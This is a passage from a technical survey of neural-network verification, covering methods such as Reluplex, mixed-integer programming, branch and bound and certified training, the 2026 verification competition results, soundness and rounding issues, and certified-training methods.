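Reluplex is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that combines logical case-splitting with arithmetic. Earlier solvers could handle only very small networks, with fewer than ten neurons according to *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) or 20 according to Katz and colleagues. A solver that treats each ReLU as an ordinary either/or statement may have to try every combination of cases.

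Reluplex puts off these splits for as long as it can. It extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programming. Each ReLU gets one variable for its input and one for its output, and the two may disagree for a while. Suppose that the question is whether y can reach 1.5 in the two-input example. A simplified run goes like this:

1. All variables start at 0. Since y is too small, the program raises it to 1.5 and raises P's output to 1.5 to match.
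2. P's input is still 0, which violates the ReLU rule, so the program raises it to 1.5.
3. P's input has to equal x₁ + x₂, so the program sets x₁ to 1 and x₂ to 0.5.
4. Q's input is now 0.5 but its output is 0. The program raises the output to 0.5, and y becomes 2.

All the rules now hold, so the input (1, 0.5) is a counterexample to the claim that y stays below 1.5. The program found it without splitting.

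If the program has to repair the same unit five times, it splits on that unit, trying each of its two states in turn. It also keeps narrowing the range of each variable, which can settle the states of other units without a split. When the ranges contradict each other, the program identifies the earlier split responsible and returns directly to it. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units settled all the others.

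Reluplex provably gives correct answers with exact arithmetic, but the program implementing it used rounded numbers for speed, which weakens the guarantee. Researchers still build on the method, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a version for convolutional networks.

### Proofs about collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Developers had used a table of more than two gigabytes to look up advice for each situation, and they explored replacing it with 45 small networks that take up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the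 system chooses the one with the lowest score.

Earlier certification work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues instead wrote ten requirements, each covering a continuous range of situations, and checked each one on the networks it applied to.

| Requirement | Checks | Proved | Counterexample | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: "clear" scores below a set threshold | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
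| Similar situation: "clear" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Other aircraft directly ahead: never advise "clear" (two versions) | 84 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left: advise "strong right" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Large vertical separation: never advise a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": advise "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
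| Consistent advice in three other situations | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The 41 proofs in the top row took about 110 hours in total. Reluplex made 1.5 million splits, or about 37,000 per network, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations.

The 35 counterexamples in the next row turned out to be harmless because the requirement was too strict. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may rate "clear" worst just after advising a turn, which Katz and colleagues judged acceptable. The counterexample to the "weak left" requirement revealed a real defect, a disagreement with the original table that had also appeared in simulations. The developers planned to correct it by retraining the network.

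Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness at five inputs of one network. At one input, they proved that no change of up to 0.025 to each input value changes the network's advice, but they found an adversarial example within 0.05. At another, the proof took six seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and four hours for changes of up to 0.1, because a larger neighbourhood leaves more units undecided.

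All these proofs concern the advice that the networks give, and none covers how the aircraft then move.

### Layer-by-layer search

In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues replaced the continuous neighbourhood of an image with a finite grid of points. Starting at the pixels or in a hidden layer, their program moves selected values up or down in fixed steps and checks whether the network's answer changes. If it finds no change, it continues layer by layer until it reaches the output, choosing steps in each new layer that can reproduce the ones it has already tried.

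The method checks only grid points, so it needs an assumption about the points between them. Huang and colleagues call a step minimal if every point along it gets the same answer as at least one of its ends. They proved that the search finds any adversarial example in the region if all steps are minimal, but they acknowledge that checking this is intractable for a large network. In one of their demonstrations, a network with two inputs gave the same answer at all nine grid points, although the region contained points with a different label. The program found one only when it searched the first hidden layer.

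A Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which the output can change, can replace the assumption, as the 2018 survey by Huang and colleagues notes. In the two-input example, y can change by at most twice the largest change to either input. With nine grid points spaced 1 apart, every point of the square is within 0.5 of a grid point in each direction. The highest value on the grid is 2, so y is at most 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 3 everywhere in the square. A spacing of 0.4 takes 36 points and lowers the limit to 2.4, which proves that y is below 2.5. But trying six values for each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit would take about 10⁶¹⁰ points.

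The search time grows exponentially with the number of values searched together, so the program searches only a small part of a large network. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* describes a test on an MNIST network whose first layer has 21,632 values. When the program could change up to 40 of them, it checked some images all the way to the output without finding an adversarial example. When it could change up to 150, it found one for most images. On VGG16, an ImageNet network with 138 million weights, the program reported that one street sign image was safe against changes to 20,000 values in the second layer, about 0.6% of that layer.

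Katz and colleagues objected that a "safe" result from this method depends on whether the grid represents the continuous region. Huang and colleagues replied that digital images are themselves discrete. They added that Reluplex's approach of encoding the whole network at once might never work for their MNIST network, which has 630,016 ReLU units. Both criticisms were fair. A grid with every brightness level would leave no gaps between digital images, but it would be too large to search, and the program's coarser steps do leave gaps.

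### Mixed-integer programming

Mixed-integer programming finds the best solution to a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers existed long before they were applied to neural networks. To use one, a verifier has to express each ReLU as linear constraints plus a variable that is either 0 or 1.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, did this with one extra variable, a, which must be 0 or 1. If a unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output p has to satisfy

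p ≥ 0, p ≥ z, p ≤ u·a, p ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

When a = 1, the constraints force p = z, so the unit is active. When a = 0, they force p = 0, so it is inactive. In the two-input example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both units. A solver that maximises y under these constraints returns exactly 2.

Many units do not need the extra variable. If l is at least 0, the unit is active for every permitted input, and if u is at most 0, it is always inactive. Tjeng and colleagues found that a large share of units are stable in this way when the permitted inputs all lie close to one image. They also dropped any label that they could prove never has the highest score.

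With these savings, the verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per digit for one MNIST network at a perturbation limit of 0.1, and for the median digit it did not have to search any cases. When Tjeng and colleagues calculated l and u over all possible images instead of only those within the limit, the average time rose to 58 seconds, and the average number of cases searched rose from about 2 to 650.

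Their verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex on a task where they compared the two, and it handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLU units. For one MNIST network at the same limit of 0.1, it found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test digits and proved that none exists for the rest. Certified accuracy, true robust accuracy and accuracy under the best possible attack are therefore all 95.62% for that network.

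### Interval and linear bounds

The solver needs the limits l and u for every unit before it starts. The fastest way to get them is interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. In the example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both range from −2 to 2. ReLU turns each range into 0 to 2, and adding the two ranges gives 0 to 4 for y.

The upper limit of 4 is correct but loose. P and Q can't both be 2, because x₂ would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Interval arithmetic includes this impossible case because it treats the two units as independent, even though they depend on the same inputs. Its bounds are exact for the inputs of the first layer of ReLUs, where the pixels vary independently, but errors can build up in every later layer.

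Linear bounds keep track of the inputs. For a unit whose input z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the ReLU curve never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

With l = −2 and u = 2, this is z/2 + 1. Adding the lines for P and Q gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The two x₂ terms cancel, which cannot happen with interval arithmetic. Letting the variable a in the mixed-integer constraints take any value between 0 and 1 gives the same line.

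The remaining error comes from the gap between the line and the ReLU. At the input (1, 0), both units output 1, but the line allows 1.5 for each, for a total of 3. A verifier that treated this total as a real output would report a false counterexample to the claim that y stays below 2.5. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that a verifier working with a simplified model must check each counterexample against the real system and refine the model if the counterexample is false.

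A verifier can choose the lower bound for each ReLU, since any line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays on or below the ReLU curve. In the example, α = 0 for both units gives y ≥ 0, which is exact, while α = 1 for both gives y ≥ 2x₁, which guarantees only y ≥ −2. The best slopes depend on the network and the property being verified, and a verifier can search for them with gradients, much as training searches for weights.

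### Branch and bound

Linear bounds are fast but sometimes too loose, and trying every combination of states is exact but usually far too slow. Branch and bound combines them by splitting only where the bounds fail. To prove that y is below 2.5 in the example, it proceeds as follows:

1. It calculates the linear bound for the whole square. The result is 3, which is not enough.
2. It splits on P. If P is inactive, y equals Q, and the linear bound is (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2. This case is finished, whatever state Q is in.
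3. If P is active, the bound is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which can still reach 3.
4. It therefore splits this case on Q. The bounds are 2x₁ ≤ 2 if Q is active and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 if Q is inactive.

The proof is complete with three final cases instead of four. The reduction is small here, but in a large network, using the bounds to settle a case early removes the need to check any of the combinations below it. Proving that y is below 3.5 requires no splits.

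α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, works this way. According to the developers' description in Ladner and colleagues' report, it calculates linear bounds on graphics processors and improves them with gradients, which is the "α" part. The "β" part builds the conditions from each split into the bounds, so that they take account of the inputs a case has ruled out. The program also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that every real input satisfies but that exclude some of the impossible combinations the linear bounds allow. For smaller networks, it can pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver. It handles many other nonlinear functions besides ReLU and can split on those too.

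The verification problem is still NP-complete, and in the worst case branch and bound has to examine an exponential number of combinations. Its running time depends mostly on how many units are unstable and how tight the bounds are.

### Sound and complete verifiers

Meng and colleagues call a proof method sound if every statement it can prove is true, and complete if it can prove every true statement. The two-input example shows both properties:

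| Method | Result | Proves y < 3.5? | Proves y < 2.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the corners | Finds y = 2 | No | No |
| Interval bounds | y ≤ 4 | No | No |
| Linear bounds | y ≤ 3 | Yes | No |
| Splitting both units | y ≤ 2 | Yes | Yes |

Interval and linear bounds are sound because they never put the limit below the real maximum, but they are incomplete because each can leave a true claim unproved. A program that accepted the highest tested value as the limit would be unsound. For the network y = 1 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁), with x₁ between −1 and 1, a program that tested only the corners would find y = 0 at each and conclude that y stays below 0.5, although y is 1 at x₁ = 0.

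Completeness also matters when a claim is false. For the false claim that y is below 1.5, a complete verifier returns a counterexample such as (1, 1). Interval bounds can neither prove nor disprove this claim or the true claim that y is below 3.5, so the user cannot tell whether the network is unsafe or the bounds are too loose.

Reluplex, mixed-integer programming, and branch and bound that splits as far as necessary are all sound and complete for ReLU networks if the arithmetic is exact. In practice, they run under a time limit. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier then behaves like an incomplete one, except that giving it more time can settle more questions.

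Tests and proofs can give very different results for the same kind of network. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) trained networks with 100 hidden units to recognise clothing and traffic signs. Between 98% and 100% of randomly altered images passed the test, depending on the definition of robustness. For networks with ordinary training, a verifier called Marabou could prove robustness for at most 1.5% of the images. Random changes can easily miss an adversarial example, and even one makes a proof of robustness impossible.

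### How far adversarial training moves the nearest adversarial example

A complete verifier can also measure the exact distance from an image to the nearest adversarial example. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex to test whether adversarial training moves adversarial examples further away or only makes them harder for attacks to find.

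They needed a very small network, so they chose one for MNIST with fewer than 100 hidden neurons and 97% accuracy. They trained one copy normally and another with Mądry and colleagues' method. For each of ten digits and each of the nine wrong labels, they ran a strong gradient attack, then used Reluplex to narrow down the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If the attack found one at a distance of 0.08, for instance, they could check whether another exists within 0.04. If Reluplex proved that none does, the minimum distance had to lie between 0.04 and 0.08, and they could try 0.06 next. They stopped when the remaining range was smaller than 0.001.

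Reluplex finished for both networks in 35 of the 90 cases. These are the average ℓ∞ distances in those cases:

| Network | Distance found by the attack | Proven minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.042 | 0.039 |
| Adversarial training | 0.180 | 0.165 |

Adversarial training made the true minimum distance to an adversarial example about 4.2 times as large. The attack overestimated this distance by a similar proportion on both networks, so the training had not simply made adversarial examples harder for the attack to find. In these 35 cases, no future attack can find an adversarial example closer than the true minimum.

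The 35 cases are the ones that Reluplex could finish, so they are not a random sample. If the unfinished cases are included, using the closest adversarial example found before time ran out, the averages are 0.061 and 0.203, still more than a threefold increase. The network was tiny and the images came from only ten digits, so the factor of 4.2 may not apply to larger networks.

Adversarial training also made 7 of the 35 cases worse, bringing the nearest adversarial example closer by 12.8% on average. In many cases, the attack's error was well above its average, with the true minimum 30% or 40% below the distance it had found, because the attack had started in the wrong direction and got stuck.

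Reluplex finished in 81 of 90 cases on the adversarially trained network, compared with 38 on the ordinary one. Carlini and colleagues suspected that fewer units in the adversarially trained network switched between active and inactive, but they measured this and found no significant difference. They could not explain why that network was easier to verify.

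## How large a network can be verified, and can the verifier be trusted?

In 2017, Reluplex took about 110 hours to prove one requirement for 41 small collision-avoidance networks, and it ran out of time on four others. At the seventh International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) in 2026, three verifiers each settled all 186 questions in a benchmark built on the same networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The competition is the best available evidence of what verifiers can handle.

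### The 2026 competition

Each question, called an instance, consisted of a network, a specification and a time limit. Thirteen verifiers attempted the instances on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a wrong answer lost 150, and running out of time earned nothing. A guess therefore raised the expected score only if it had more than a 15 in 16 chance of being accepted. The organisers grouped related instances into benchmarks and scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark got 100. The main track had 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 2,400.

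Ladner and colleagues report these results for five of the tools on the main track's 3,373 instances:

| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Total settled | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
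| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 |

Vibecheck came second, although Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It combines mostly known techniques, including linear bounds, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a graphics processor. Wehbe and Bak also worked on nnenum, an older verifier that came eleventh.

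SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs a PGD attack and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It settled 46% of the main track's instances, so almost half of them do not need an advanced verifier.

### What the instances contain

α,β-CROWN settled 93.8% of the main track, but that figure depends heavily on which instances the organisers included. Nearly a third of them concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights. These classifiers do not read text. A language model has already turned each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proof covers only what happens to those numbers afterwards.

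| Benchmark | Weights | What may change | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 numbers | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 inputs | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Every pixel value, by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| Indoor object recognition | 0.5–7.4 million | Camera position or angle | 99 of 100 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 pixel values | 160 of 200 |
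| VGG16 (ImageNet) | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 of 18 |

VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most units firmly active or inactive. The indoor benchmark also has millions of weights, but its camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by angles such as 0.00025 degrees, much less than the camera on a moving robot would.

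The number of weights is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. The ReluSplitter benchmark, for example, rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more units can switch between active and inactive, which makes the same property harder to prove. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck nevertheless settled all 120 of its instances.

Some benchmarks are harder than a random sample. For CIFAR-100, the designers removed images that simple linear bounds could already verify. For the vision transformers, they also removed images on which a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts succeeded. α,β-CROWN proved 61.5% of the remaining vision transformer cases, so this figure is its success rate on difficult cases, not the network's certified accuracy.

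Memory also limits the size of network that can be verified. Standard programs need all the weights and bound coefficients to fit on one graphics processor, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026). A linear bound on one unit can need a coefficient for every input. For 100,000 units and VGG16's 150,528 inputs, that would be 15 billion numbers, or about 60 gigabytes at four bytes each. The processor α,β-CROWN used in the competition had 24 gigabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divide the work among several processors, using methods that developers already use to train large models. This allows larger networks to fit, but a difficult proof may still require checking an exponential number of cases.

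### Timeouts on networks trained for provability

Verifiers also run out of time on networks trained to be easier to verify. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, who proposed one of the benchmarks, describes a test of six such networks on 10,000 images each. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image and timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts, about 5%. These timeouts alone used about 35 days of computing time.

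On CIFAR-10, the timeouts affected just over 1% of images at a perturbation limit of 8/255. At 2/255, they affected 6.58% of images for one network and 14.33% for a wider version of it. α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 66.04% of images on the narrower network and 60.28% on the wider one. Adding the undecided images gives upper limits of 72.62% and 74.61% on the share of images for which each network could be robust. The wider network may therefore be the more robust of the two, but these results are not enough to determine whether it is.

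For the competition, Kaulen selected 60 of these questions, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60 with an average time limit of six minutes, and Vibecheck settled 33.

### Transformers and language models

Language models and many newer image classifiers are transformers, which are harder to verify than the networks that Reluplex was built for. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. A transformer's attention layers, which determine how much each token affects the others, also multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. Suppose that two such numbers, u and v, each range from −1 to 1. A verifier can use either of two linear upper bounds on their product:

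uv ≤ u − v + 1 and uv ≤ v − u + 1.

At u = 1 and v = −1, the product is −1. The first bound allows 3 there, while the second is exact. At u = −1 and v = 1, the first is exact and the second allows 3.

The leading earlier method always used the same one of the two bounds. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine them. The smaller of two numbers a and b equals a − ReLU(a − b), so they write the better bound with a ReLU and then apply the linear bounds already developed for ReLU networks. They tested this on ten transformers that judge whether a text is positive or negative, including the compact language model TinyBERT. For most of the 1,400 tasks, the new bounds were more precise than the old ones but took longer to compute. They describe the verification of transformers as still "at a very early stage".

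In the largest end-to-end result, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports verifying GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. The researchers know of no earlier result at that size. The proof covers only tiny shifts in the tokens' embeddings. By their calibration, a shift of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the proof does not cover replacing even one word of the prompt.

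The GPT-2 result is also weaker than a strict proof, because one of its error terms is an estimate from sampling, multiplied by a safety factor of 2. A provable bound on this error exists, but it is much looser. On a small artificial transformer, the sampled estimate was at most 1.33% of that bound. Attacks on 450 combinations of input and perturbation limit found no counterexample, which supports the estimate but does not prove it.

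For GPT-2 medium, with 355 million weights, the same researchers checked a narrower property, whether one part of an attention layer keeps giving the most weight to the same token. They certified this in 41.1% of cases, while attacks found no violation in 90.9%. Each input took about 45 minutes.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) modifies a network of GPT-2's size to make it easier to analyse, then verifies a small circuit that closes quotation marks. The verification covers only a fixed set of 1,280 prompts, and the paper does not aim to verify whole language models.

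### What the competition counts as a proof

A "proved" verdict is harder to check than a counterexample, and the organisers usually do not know the right answer. They accept such a verdict unless another tool submits a valid counterexample.

This rule is lenient enough that an entry can earn credit for proofs by testing. SobolBox searches for the highest and lowest outputs and reports a property as proved if the values it finds do not violate it. Its developer calls the resulting verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". The competition still credited SobolBox with 204 proofs and counted only two of its answers as incorrect.

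The published error counts combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they cannot show how often a "proved" verdict is wrong. Agate had 955 incorrect results, the most of any tool, while NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. Agate's developer attributes its poor performance partly to a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

An accepted verdict can also be doubtful. ACT, the tool that came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. No tool submitted a counterexample, so all 200 counted as correct. Those 77 extra proofs account for 38.5 of the 56 points that α,β-CROWN lost from a perfect score. They seem doubtful because ACT settled only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances and gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere.

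*Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Marabou claimed proofs for every instance of the same benchmark in 2023, and that these later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. As a safeguard, ACT runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that the results lie within the calculated bounds. Its 200 proofs may be right, but the benchmark is badly suited to exposing a mistake because its designers removed the images with easily found adversarial examples.

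### Hidden counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench, a set of networks with planted counterexamples, to test verifiers against known answers. They start from a random input with a random label and choose another point within the perturbation limit. They train the network to give a wrong label at that point, while adversarial training removes the counterexamples that attacks can find elsewhere. The wrong label's score must be only slightly ahead, because a large lead would make the planted point easier for an attack to find.

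The original benchmark has 26 networks and 206 planted counterexamples. It exposed real bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, three of the best-known verifiers.

The 2026 competition used a newer version with two networks and 60 instances. α,β-CROWN found 45 valid counterexamples, Vibecheck 39 and PyRAT 7. SuperSimple, which relies on PGD to find them, found none. A developer who tested these networks only with PGD would have missed an adversarial example in at least 45 of the 60 instances.

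α,β-CROWN's only incorrect result in the main track came from this benchmark, as did eight of NeuralSAT's. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed the benchmark itself.

The competition also included 100 networks built from logic puzzles, half of them solvable, so the right answer was known for each. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and a tool called Bright got all 100 right. Passing such tests makes a serious bug less likely, but a verifier can still have bugs that these networks do not trigger.

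### Rounding errors

A verifier without bugs can still prove something false about the network as it actually runs. Most verification methods treat the network as a formula with exact real numbers, but computers round. A common 32-bit number holds only about seven significant digits. Take the formula

y = (x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216.

In exact arithmetic, y equals x, so a verifier can prove that y is at least 0.6 whenever x is between 0.6 and 1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the next representable number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. Adding x to 16,777,216 therefore gives a sum that rounds back to 16,777,216, and y is 0 for every x in that range.

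Networks rarely combine numbers of such different sizes, so rounding usually matters only for inputs where two labels have almost the same score. But a proof has to cover those inputs too, and an attacker can search for them. Rounding also depends on the order of additions, which can vary between processors, so the same network may give slightly different scores on different processors.

The verifier also rounds its own calculations. α,β-CROWN uses 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but do not claim this for graphics processors.

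Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the specification's limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another submitted an accepted counterexample to it. In 2026, the input had to satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers calculated the output with one fixed version of a standard program. If the output missed the forbidden range by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the counterexample could not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this standard program also rounds, so borderline cases have no answer that holds on every computer.

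Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 test programs for this purpose, ranging from single functions to whole networks. Each has a known correct verdict and is a complete program in the C programming language, so general software verifiers can analyse it without a special format for neural networks.

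### Reduced-precision networks

Developers often store weights with fewer digits to save memory, but a proof about the original network may not hold for the rounded one. For example, in the linear cat-and-dog classifier with 3,072 inputs, the worst permitted change to a cat image with a score of 1.2 lowers the score by 0.96, leaving a margin of about 0.24. If rounding changes each weight by at most r, the score can shift by up to 3,072 × r, because no input exceeds 1.

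Eight bits give 256 possible values. If they are evenly spaced from −0.01 to 0.01, r is about 0.00004 and the score shifts by at most 0.12, so the proof still holds. Four bits give only 16 values, so the shift could be as large as 2 and the developer would have to verify the rounded network separately.

In the most extreme case, each weight is either −1 or 1. This simplifies the arithmetic, but it did not make the competition's three traffic-sign classifiers of this kind easy to verify. They had 0.9 to 1.8 million weights, almost all limited to those two values. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, and no tool proved any of the properties.

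### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier could output a proof along with its verdict. A much simpler program could then check each step, so users would not have to trust the large, complicated verifier. For the two-input network in the previous section, a proof that y stays below 2.5 would list the three final cases from branch and bound, each with the inequality that settles it.

The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility and that each inequality follows from the limits on the inputs. This check does not depend on how the verifier chose the splits or found the bounds. The checker can also use exact fractions, which removes rounding errors from the proof. A mistake in the verifier would then produce a proof that fails the check instead of a false guarantee.

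A proof with millions of splits must record every final case, and the checker has to go through them all. Researchers have worked on proof-producing verifiers since at least 2022, but VNN-COMP does not yet require such proofs. Ladner and colleagues call this a longer-term goal. Even a checked proof would apply to the network as an exact formula, so a developer would still have to show that rounding in the deployed program cannot change the result.

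## Can a network be trained so that its robustness can be proved?

Developers who want a proof of robustness can train the network to be easy to verify. Certified training does this by running a simple verifier at every training step. A second method limits how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes, and a third takes a vote over the network's predictions on many noisy copies of the input. All three give guarantees that adversarial training does not, but the resulting networks usually make many more mistakes on unaltered photographs.

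### Why adversarially trained networks are hard to verify

PGD training lowers the loss on the altered images that the attack finds. It does nothing to tighten the bounds that a verifier calculates, which can be very loose even if the network is robust. If every unit in a layer adds up 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and each input can move by r, interval arithmetic lets the sum move by 100 × 0.1 × r = 10r. Unrelated changes to the inputs would mostly cancel and typically move the sum by only about r. Leaving aside the ReLUs, which cut off part of each range, seven such layers could widen the intervals by a factor of ten million.

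In *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024) attribute the difficulty to this build-up of errors. Linear bounds are tighter, but they also accumulate errors, and a verifier may then have to split on so many units that it runs out of time. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports that the problem occurs on MNIST as well as with Mao and colleagues' PGD network on CIFAR-10. The verifier α,β-CROWN could not prove an adversarially trained network robust on any of the first ten digits, although the network had 98.97% accuracy under AutoAttack at a limit of 0.1. Network size also matters, since earlier researchers managed exact calculations for much smaller PGD-trained networks.

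### Training on a proved bound

Certified training replaces the worst case that an attack finds with a limit that no attack can exceed. Let zᵢ be the correct label's score minus the score of another label i. The cross-entropy loss is then

L = log(1 + the sum of e^(−zᵢ) over all other labels),

which rises whenever one of these gaps shrinks. The training program calculates a guaranteed minimum for each gap over all permitted images and puts these minimums into the formula. This gives

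loss on the attacked image ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss from the proved bounds.

Suppose there are two labels, PGD finds an image with a gap of 1.5, and the smallest gap on any permitted image is 1.2. Interval arithmetic might guarantee only that the gap is at least −3. The losses for these three gaps are 0.20, 0.26 and 3.05. Adversarial training lowers the first loss, and certified training lowers the third. Once the third loss falls below log 2, about 0.69, the training image provably has no adversarial example.

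The simplest version is interval bound propagation (IBP), which Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe in detail. It stores the possible values in each layer as a list of centres, c, and a list of half-widths, r:

1. At the input, c is the image and every half-width is ε.
2. A layer with weights W and constants b turns the centres into Wc + b and the half-widths into |W|r, where |W| is the weights without their signs.
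3. For a ReLU layer, the program applies the ReLU to both ends of each interval, c − r and c + r, and calculates the new centres and half-widths.
4. At the output, it calculates the smallest possible gaps and the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower that loss.

Wide intervals can make training unstable at first, so developers begin with ordinary training and raise ε gradually from zero. This took hundreds of passes through the data in the original method.

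The two-input network from the section on formal verification shows how IBP training affects a network. Its output, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), never exceeds 2, but interval arithmetic gives a limit of 4. Another network, 2 × ReLU(x₁), has the same true maximum, and its interval limit is exactly 2. If the output is the score of a wrong label, the equal maximums don't favour either network under adversarial training, but IBP favours the second because its interval limit is lower. However, the second network ignores x₂, which may have been useful for classifying unaltered inputs.

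### Why looser bounds can train better

Interval bounds are the loosest in common use, but training with them has generally worked better than training with tighter bounds. According to De Palma (2026) in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, this is because loose bounds change more smoothly as the weights change.

A small weight change can make the linear lower bound on a ReLU unit jump, whereas the ends of an interval move continuously with the weights. For a unit with input z, the lower bound can be the flat line 0 or the sloping line z, and a simple rule chooses the sloping line whenever the range of z extends further above zero than below it. If z ranges from −1 to 0.99, the rule chooses the flat line, so the lower bound at z = −1 is 0. If a small weight change raises the top of the range to 1.01, the rule switches to the sloping line, and the lower bound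 at z = −1 drops to −1. The gradient does not reflect this jump.

The network also adapts to the bounds during training. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, earlier research found that training with interval bound propagation (IBP) makes interval bounds tighter, while training with other bounds does not.

Tighter sets can still be useful. Koller and colleagues use zonotopes, shapes built by adding line segments to a central point, which represent how values depend on one another. Their training loss directly penalises the size of the set of possible outputs. They report results competitive with other robust training methods, and fast verifiers can check the resulting networks without splitting the problem into cases.

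### Mixing attacks with bounds

Training with IBP alone tends to overestimate the worst-case loss and therefore restrict the network too much. Newer methods aim for a training loss between an attack's estimate of the worst case and the proved upper bound.

SABR, from 2023, runs PGD and then draws a small box around the point it finds, within the full perturbation limit. It calculates interval bounds only for that box. If the box is a tenth as wide as the full region, the intervals start a tenth as wide and have less room to grow. MTL-IBP, from 2024, adds the two losses together:

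L = α × (IBP loss) + (1 − α) × (PGD loss).

In the earlier example, with losses of 3.05 and 0.20, α = 0.02 gives a mixed loss of about 0.26, which happens to match the true worst-case loss. In general the mixed loss may be lower than the worst-case loss, so a low value doesn't prove that the network is robust. SABR's loss may also be too low, because SABR leaves out most of the permitted images. A complete verifier has to check the trained network afterwards.

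These are Mao and colleagues' results for a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
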